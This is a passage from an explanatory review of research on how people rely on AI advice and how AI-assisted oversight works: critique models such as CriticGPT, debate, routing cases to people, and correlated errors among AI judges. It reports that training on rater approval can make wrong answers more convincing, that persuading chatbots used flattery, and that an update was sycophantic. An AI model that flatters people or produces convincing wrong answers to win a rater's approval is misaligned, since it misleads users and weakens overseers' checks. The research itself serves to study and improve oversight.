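People may also accept explanations without examining them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making 199 crowdworkers think before they saw an AI's advice. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait 30 seconds, and some saw the advice only if they clicked a button. The workers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

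| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Advice after a step to prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Having to think before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. The extra step also made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% if they had to think first. Under-reliance on correct advice therefore probably offset some of the benefit of the extra step.

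Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by user ratings might therefore reject the one that best protects users from the AI's mistakes. The extra step also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, it raised their accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Accuracy among the other participants rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

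Asking people for their own answer first is one of the three interventions, so an experiment that measures reliance by recording people's first answers may find less over-reliance than occurs in ordinary use.

### Advice from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this is probably because people prefer longer answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an imaginary chatbot. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments. Links to sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers while still increasing reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted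 itself. A contradiction is a useful warning because readers can spot it without knowing the subject, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

If people can't judge an answer, they might still learn from experience how far to trust the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with science and reasoning questions that had two possible answers. Each participant discussed five questions with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The first four conversations established the adviser's record, and the fifth tested whether participants followed it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been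 wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant, so participants apparently had not noticed when the model was wrong every time.

Models persuaded people more when they gave arguments for an answer than when they only stated it, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. With feedback, people also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% versus 65% of the time).

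Access to an AI's answers can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, which the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

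Financial incentives for accuracy helped a little in one experiment. People earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. With these incentives, people with access to the AI consulted it slightly less and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but they still almost never declined to answer.

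Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning problems that make it easy to give a quick wrong answer, along with a chatbot secretly set to be either right or confidently wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

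Such experiments are good at showing how a plausible wrong answer affects people, but they can't show whether having an AI's help is harmful on average, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, although all but one of the models also did some harm.

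### When agreement adds no evidence

A person also has to decide how much more confident to be when the AI agrees with her. Suppose a diagnosis starts at even odds, and a doctor and an AI are each right 75% of the time. If they agree and worked from independent evidence, each opinion multiplies the odds by 3, giving 9 to 1, so the doctor can be 90% confident. But if both read the same blood test in the same way, the second opinion adds nothing, and she can be only 75% confident. Treating such opinions as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

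In this example, double-counting makes the doctor too confident but doesn't change her diagnosis. It can also change her decision. Suppose the blood test favours the disease by 3 to 1, but her examination of the patient counts against it by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 5, a 38% chance of disease. The AI has seen only the blood test and reports a 75% chance. If she treats that as new evidence, her odds become 9 to 5, a 64% chance of disease. The AI has made no mistake, but counting the blood test twice has led her to overrule her own examination.

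Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University set out the theory in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues' *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). A second paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), extended it and applied it to data. MIT publicised that paper in a press release on 30 November 2026. In the model, the person and the AI each hold a set of clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores overlap completely adds up the evidence like this:

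total = her log-odds + w × the AI's log-odds

She answers yes if the total is positive. The weight w is her trust in the AI, with 1 meaning that she takes its evidence at face value. Each partner's capability, τ, measures the strength of its evidence, and its accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ gives the area under the bell curve up to that point. Seeing the AI's answer makes her less accurate if

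AI's τ < her τ × (w + 2 × overlap − 2) / w

This can happen only if the overlap is greater than 1 − w/2. For someone who is right 75% of the time alone, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Trust (w) | She does better alone if the AI's accuracy is | The two together do best if it is | The AI does better alone if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Never | Below 80% | Above 80% |
| 50% | 0.5 | Never | Below 79% | Above 79% |
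| 90% | 1 | Below 73% | 73% to 76% | Above 76% |
| 90% | 0.5 | Below 70% | 70% to 76% | Above 76% |

When a person and an AI share most of their evidence, they have little room for synergy. Distrust can help, because a person who gives the AI half weight counts the shared evidence one and a half times instead of twice. At high overlap, a stronger AI can even lower the person's accuracy more than a very weak one, since it repeats more of what the person already knows. But with 90% overlap and full trust, the person's accuracy falls only from 75% to about 74% at worst. This happens when the AI is right 64% of the time, and the person's accuracy recovers as the AI improves beyond that.

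MIT's press release, which WebWire reproduces as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes pairs that do worse than either partner would alone. This goes further than the formulas for a person who ignores overlap, in which the pair can do worse than the better partner but never worse than both.

The researchers suggest training AI systems on what people tend to miss. Making a system more capable would not necessarily reduce its overlap with what a person already knows. If the system picks up clues at random from those available, the expected share of its clues that the person already has equals the person's share of all available clues, however many the system learns.

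Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI recommended a definite answer.

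Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it. Workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers using Llama scored 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that Llama scored alone.

The double-counting featured in the publicity hardly mattered here. Estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely. The larger problem was that workers relied too little on the AI, giving its evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight in the researchers' model. At that level of trust, seeing the AI's answer could make workers less accurate only if overlap exceeded 86%.

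Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the worker and the AI by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The workers had read Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not use, and this seems to have helped them spot its mistakes.

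### Whether some people are better at working with AI

People differ in how well they make these judgements. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) also used ChatBench, with 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 questions. They estimated each person's ability to answer alone and their ability to answer with AI, adjusting for each question's difficulty. A model with two abilities per person predicted the answers considerably better than a model with one, which suggests that working with AI takes a separate skill.

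People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Llama raised their performance by an estimated 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. Weaker performers gained most, so the differences between people shrank. People who did better alone also tended to do better with AI, but their ranking changed considerably. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone.

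To find out what the separate skill might be, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages to the AI for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. Someone asking about the leftover rice would show this by mentioning that the pan stood out overnight, which the AI could not otherwise know. People with higher scores did better with AI but not clearly better alone. People also tended to get better replies from the AI on the questions where their own scores were higher. This fits the failures of the medical chatbot users who left important symptoms out of their first message.

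However, the score is based on the messages themselves, and a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. The trait is also hard to judge from a short conversation. In a sample of 120 conversations, individual human raters hardly agreed with one another, though the language models' scores matched the average human rating moderately well.

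Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy right answers, because they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. They contrast this with one-way advice in Bansal and colleagues' data, where people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. People with AI also achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

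The two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems as well as in dialogue, so comparing them doesn't establish that dialogue lets people repair the AI's mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, dialogue made wrong advice more persuasive. But those models argued for a fixed answer, whereas ChatBench users could question a model meant to help them.

Researchers also disagree about the baseline, which is how accurate the AI is alone. Riedl and Weidmann report 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, and find that people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues, using part of the same dataset, find the opposite, probably in large part because they exclude cases where the AI gave no definite answer. If the models were more accurate in conversation than in Riedl and Weidmann's test of them alone, some of the apparent synergy would be people accepting a right answer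 from the AI.

Both AI models date from 2024, and systems in late 2026 are far stronger. Riedl and Weidmann expect skill at working with AI to become more valuable as models improve, because in their data that skill helped most on questions the AI tended to get right. In Kong and colleagues' model, though, a capable enough AI still does better alone than with a person unless people get better at using it.

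### Whether these experiments can show bias

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call decisions biased only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice. By this standard, someone who follows an AI that is right 90% of the time may be deciding well even when its answer turns out to be wrong.

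They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants know that it is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its warnings are right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is delayed, then out of 100 flights it gives 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a warning is right only 31% of the time. If booking a delayed flight is as bad as passing up a punctual one, people should follow the warning when half of flights are delayed and ignore it when one in ten is. Participants don't know which case they are in, so a researcher who counts how often they follow false warnings is partly measuring their guesses about how common delays are.

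Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of decisions made with AI. In 39, the task had a correct answer that participants could be uncertain about, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the experiment, and only seven consistently used the same scoring to pay participants and to judge them.

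Payment affects when people follow an AI's answer because it gives them a goal. Bansal and colleagues paid participants for each right answer and added a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn the bonus by always copying it. Those who wanted the bonus had a reason to overrule the AI more often than accuracy alone would justify.

Many of the findings hold despite this objection. If researchers assign people to conditions at random, they can still conclude that explanations or a 30-second wait changed what people did. But they can't conclude that people were irrational unless they give participants more information. This limit applies to Kong and colleagues' finding that workers gave the AI too little weight. The researchers calculated the ideal weight from each model's accuracy on each question in up to 50 attempts. Each worker saw only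 one conversation and couldn't know whether the model would have been right every time or only half the time, so some of the apparent distrust may be a reasonable response to not knowing.

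## Judges who use AI to check AI

A rater may be unable to check a long program or a summary of a document she hasn't read. Wen and colleagues found that training on raters' approval can make wrong answers to such tasks more convincing. Several research groups have therefore given raters an AI to help them judge, an approach they call *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*. The approach assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. A programmer may need an hour to find a bug in someone else's code but only a minute to confirm it once a reviewer points to the line.

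A rater who accepts bad advice from an AI can do more harm than an ordinary user who ends up with one wrong answer, because the rater's mistake can enter the training data and affect many later answers.

### Critiques of summaries

In the critique method, a model points out faults in an answer and a person decides whether each fault is real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers first trained a model on summaries written by raters. Raters then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model on both tasks. Finally, raters marked which of the new model's critiques were helpful, so that it could learn to rank its critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique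 pointed out that the setting was a video game.

In the experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Raters with this help found about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while raters working alone criticised 54% and gave an average of 5.6.

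Raters could have listed more faults with AI help because they were accepting bad critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the share of valid critiques stayed roughly the same with help.

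Even with help from AI, raters missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggest that models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, a rater inserted a subtle bug into a program and described it as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked raters to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The same rater then compared several critiques of the program, which was fairly easy because they knew where the bug was. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT with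 ordinary RLHF.

When reviewing a program, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques, and a search picked the one with the highest

score = reward + length bonus × number of passages criticised

The researchers could adjust the length bonus. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments per program, though some also didn't know particular Python libraries.

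The researchers also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and raters had already found.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People working with CriticGPT edited the critiques it wrote. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. Together, the person and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone could at the same level of coverage, whatever length bonus it used, but they did not cover more of the serious problems. The value of this improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed bug, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best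 for training.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that a second rater preferred critiques written with AI help over those written without it more than 60% of the time. Bugs invented by the AI sometimes led raters into mistakes. OpenAI was nonetheless starting to use such AI critics in its RLHF rating.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view and, in 24% of cases, lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. Without critiques, second raters substantially lowered the ratings of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

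McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot trained on the assisted ratings would write better code, because this would have been expensive. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which would do more harm than raters' random mistakes.

### Debate

A rater who reads a critique sees only the case against an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each can attack the other's case before a judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. In each of three rounds, the debaters saw the earlier rounds and then simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. A program marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, and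 judges knew to trust only marked quotations.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. If this holds more widely, training models to win debates would be safer than training them to win a rater's approval without an opponent.

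The judges' disadvantage in this experiment was unusual, however. They could understand the story as well as anyone but hadn't read it, so a few genuine quotations could settle many questions. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could have invented a different story to suit the wrong answer. The experiment measured how much a person can learn from models she has no reason to trust. It did not test judges who see all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning, which is the more likely problem with a difficult proof or program. The judges also did no better than a model that could read the story, since GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when given the text.

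An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for judging other forms of assistance. The comparison group in both studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) could consult a strong model that was free to give its own answer. The more elaborate forms of assistance gave judges no overall advantage over consulting that model.

Debate has helped people judge disputed claims, but the evidence is mixed on whether people or AI models are better judges of a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. After debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from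 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI models did not benefit.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to label rewards in training rather than to assist people. It cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight in four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the model under review got stronger.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a person

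In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked which cases people should judge at all. The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate, and high-quality raters had supplied reference verdicts for 1,918 sentences. An AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict.

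The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of ordinary raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The researchers let people decide those sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the rest:

gain over the AI alone = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

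This is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which brought accuracy to 89.3%.

Next, they gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

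Showing the AI's verdict with its confidence also caused over-reliance. Showing only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a good source is still useful to someone who hasn't seen the AI's mistaken conclusion. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which neither helped nor harmed. It had twice as much text as any other version, and raters may have ignored it.

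When several raters with quotations judged each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may account for some of this, because people from the earlier experiments could take part. In a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and quotations no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

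### Experiments in 2026

Two later studies tried to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on tasks that included long documents, difficult science questions and detecting deception. On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. Using confidence to decide which questions to send to people gave 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

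Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, and the gain on those it had answered wrongly was not significant.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People and models were closer in accuracy here. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet.

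| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to choose would score 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Some combinations improved accuracy, but no method did so consistently.

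People's answers were more like the AI's when they had its help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help but 20.6% when they saw Sonnet's three most likely answers. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help. Another method, in which Gemini split a task into parts and left the uncertain ones to the person, showed a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as proof of cause and effect, but the results match the over-reliance in the DeepMind experiments.

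The share of questions that only people got right would probably be lower in everyday work, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard and left out datasets on which a model scored 70% or more.

### When the person improves the result

The person adds something only if she catches some errors that the AI misses, and if she or the rule that combines their answers can identify those cases. Let p be the share of cases where only the person is right, and m the share where only the AI is right. If the final verdict follows her in a fraction c of the first group and a fraction e of the second, the gain over the AI alone is c × p − e × m, as it is for doctors who take an AI's advice. This is positive only if c/e is greater than m/p. In Shi and colleagues' results for Sonnet, m/p is about 1.2, so the verdict has to follow the person only slightly more often when she alone is right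 than when the AI alone is right. In Xu and colleagues' data, p is 8.9% and m works out at about 28%, so the verdict would have to follow her more than three times as often.

On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. By contrast, the confidence of DeepMind's AI rater was fairly accurate, which is a large part of why DeepMind's method worked.

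AI assistance can also make people less likely to be right when the AI is wrong. When people saw Sonnet's most likely answers, the share of questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. An assistant can therefore make a rater more accurate but less useful as a check on the AI.

The way a developer organises the work may rule out some corrections. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, people reviewed only the records of AI agents' work in which at least one judge had flagged an error. This saves much reading and shows how many of the flags are right. But if every judge misses the errors in a record, no person reviews that record, and c is zero for those errors.

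### Errors that the helper shares

An AI helper may miss errors because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it checks. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it reviewed started from the same parameters, and Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and to criticise them. If a model has never learned that some toxins in rice survive reheating, it may recommend reheating and then find no fault with the advice.

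Both critics found real faults, so a shared origin doesn't make a critic useless. But the CriticGPT tests relied on bugs that people had inserted or already found, so they couldn't measure how many bugs people and the critic both miss.

Choosing a helper from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines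 AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when it did not know the answer itself.

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

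effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation of errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

These studies measure errors against reference answers, which can be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge disagreed with human raters in the same places. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the raters, and the data could not separate these causes. Forecasts avoid this problem because events show whether they were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the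 usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A model's errors are also less similar to people's than to another model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two answers would give about 78% to 79% accuracy for a model paired with people, and 74.9% for the two models paired together. This is a good reason to keep people in the process, but a rule that sends them only the cases where the AI has low confidence may lose the advantage, because it accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confidently wrong.

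## How researchers assess the words "team" and "centaur"

A rater who uses one AI to check another depends on both systems, and both may miss the same error. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, disagree about whether to call this a team. They disagree partly about whether AI does what people normally expect of a teammate. Researchers have also tested whether the word "team" changes people's behaviour, for example by leading them to check an AI's work less carefully. Other critics object that calling a user and an AI partners leaves out the people whose judgements trained the AI.

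### What a teammate has to do

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of American scientists, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and work towards a particular goal. An AI can belong to a team if it takes on a role and the members rely on one another's work. It doesn't have to resemble a person, since people and animals also make good teams. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University similarly proposed treating machine teammates as "members of another species", an idea that McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, found helpful.

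Teammates also need to predict one another. The National Academies call this a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the equipment, the task and each member's abilities and needs. They describe an experiment in which people and an AI controlled a remotely piloted aircraft together. The AI could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information its human teammates needed, so they had to ask for it, which caused delays. The people gradually adapted to the AI's behaviour, and coordination broke down across the team. The two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had studied their engines, but the engines had no model of them, so the understanding was one-sided.

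Other researchers set stricter requirements for calling an AI a teammate. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of labels for AI, cites O'Neill and colleagues, who require a teammate to make some decisions with little or no human oversight. It also cites Groom and Nass, who objected in 2007 that AI has no personal needs. They doubted that people would accept robots as teammates, because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self.

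A common goal is also hard to establish, because a chatbot behaves as its developer trained it to, and the developer's interests may differ from the user's. OpenAI trained its sycophantic update of April 2025 partly on users' approval, which was not the goal of a user who wanted an accurate answer.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "responsibility". A navigator is responsible for navigation in the sense that it is her job, and an AI can be responsible in this sense too. She is also answerable if the plane goes off course. Her employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss her, and she may feel guilty. None of this applies to an AI in the ordinary way. The National Academies' definition requires only the first meaning, while many critics of the word "teammate" are concerned with the second.

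### The case for "tool"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since 1997 about how much initiative software should take. That year he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew the user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) expects future technologies to be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than teammates.

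Shneiderman's argument starts from the second kind of responsibility. People answer for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. A digital camera contains a lot of AI, but the photographer still decides which picture to take. Shneiderman also wants AI systems to record their activity, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so investigators can find out what went wrong. He objects to machines that act like friends, because computers have no emotions.

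The National Academies committee replies that calling an AI a teammate implies neither that it is humanlike nor that people lose control of it. A pilot can command a crew and make every final decision, and the navigator is still part of the team. The committee agrees with Shneiderman that humanlike features are misleading. It keeps the word mainly so that designers can draw on more than three decades of research into what makes teams effective. But it says it is unclear whether methods developed for human teams, or for people working with animals, suit teams that include AI. Until someone shows that they do, the existing research is a better reason to study AI as a teammate than to call it one.

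Both sides want people to stay in charge, so they disagree less than the two words suggest. Shneiderman's requirement is good, but calling a chatbot a tool does nothing to meet it. Unlike a hammer, which does much the same thing every time, a chatbot may give opposite advice to two people with nearly identical symptoms.

Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, suspects that describing AI as a teammate is misguided, and blames the technology industry for words such as "copilot" and "teammate". These words may do little harm if they are only marketing terms. Several experiments have tested whether they affect how people treat an AI.

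### Giving the same system different labels

In the most direct test of trust, *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online with a commercial language model. The researchers presented the same model to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" more and wrote to it in more positive language. Flathmann and colleagues regard this as an improvement, but the label did not make the model more reliable, so the added trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little before.

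The experiments in *What's in a Name?* suggest why the label "teammate" might increase trust and why it might backfire. In one, 505 students imagined that an AI, described as either a tool or a teammate, had joined their team. Those who read "teammate" credited the AI with more ability to plan and act, and more feelings. Students who credited it with more ability to plan also expected it to be more useful. But among students who saw the same degree of mind in the AI, those who read "teammate" expected it to be *less* useful and harder to work with, and were less keen to use it. The two effects partly cancelled out, so the label seemed to make no difference on two of these three measures until the researchers separated the effects.

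That separation is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign how much of a mind each student saw in the AI. The students also never used an AI in the experiment. In a separate survey of 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who already thought of it as a teammate found it more useful and trusted it more. An employer who announces that new software is a teammate may not get the same result, since the employees in the survey formed their views through use.

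Labels can also matter very little. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people cooperate differently in a group when one member is labelled an AI instead of a human. Participants received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole. The group's behaviour predicted how much they contributed, but the label did not. Participants with an AI-labelled member in their group felt slightly less pressure to match the others. They considered the AI trustworthy and part of the team, but more of a tool than a teammate, and most said they would not blame it for failures.

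### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Whether people catch an AI's mistakes matters more for safety than trust and cooperation do. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in finance and human resources in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

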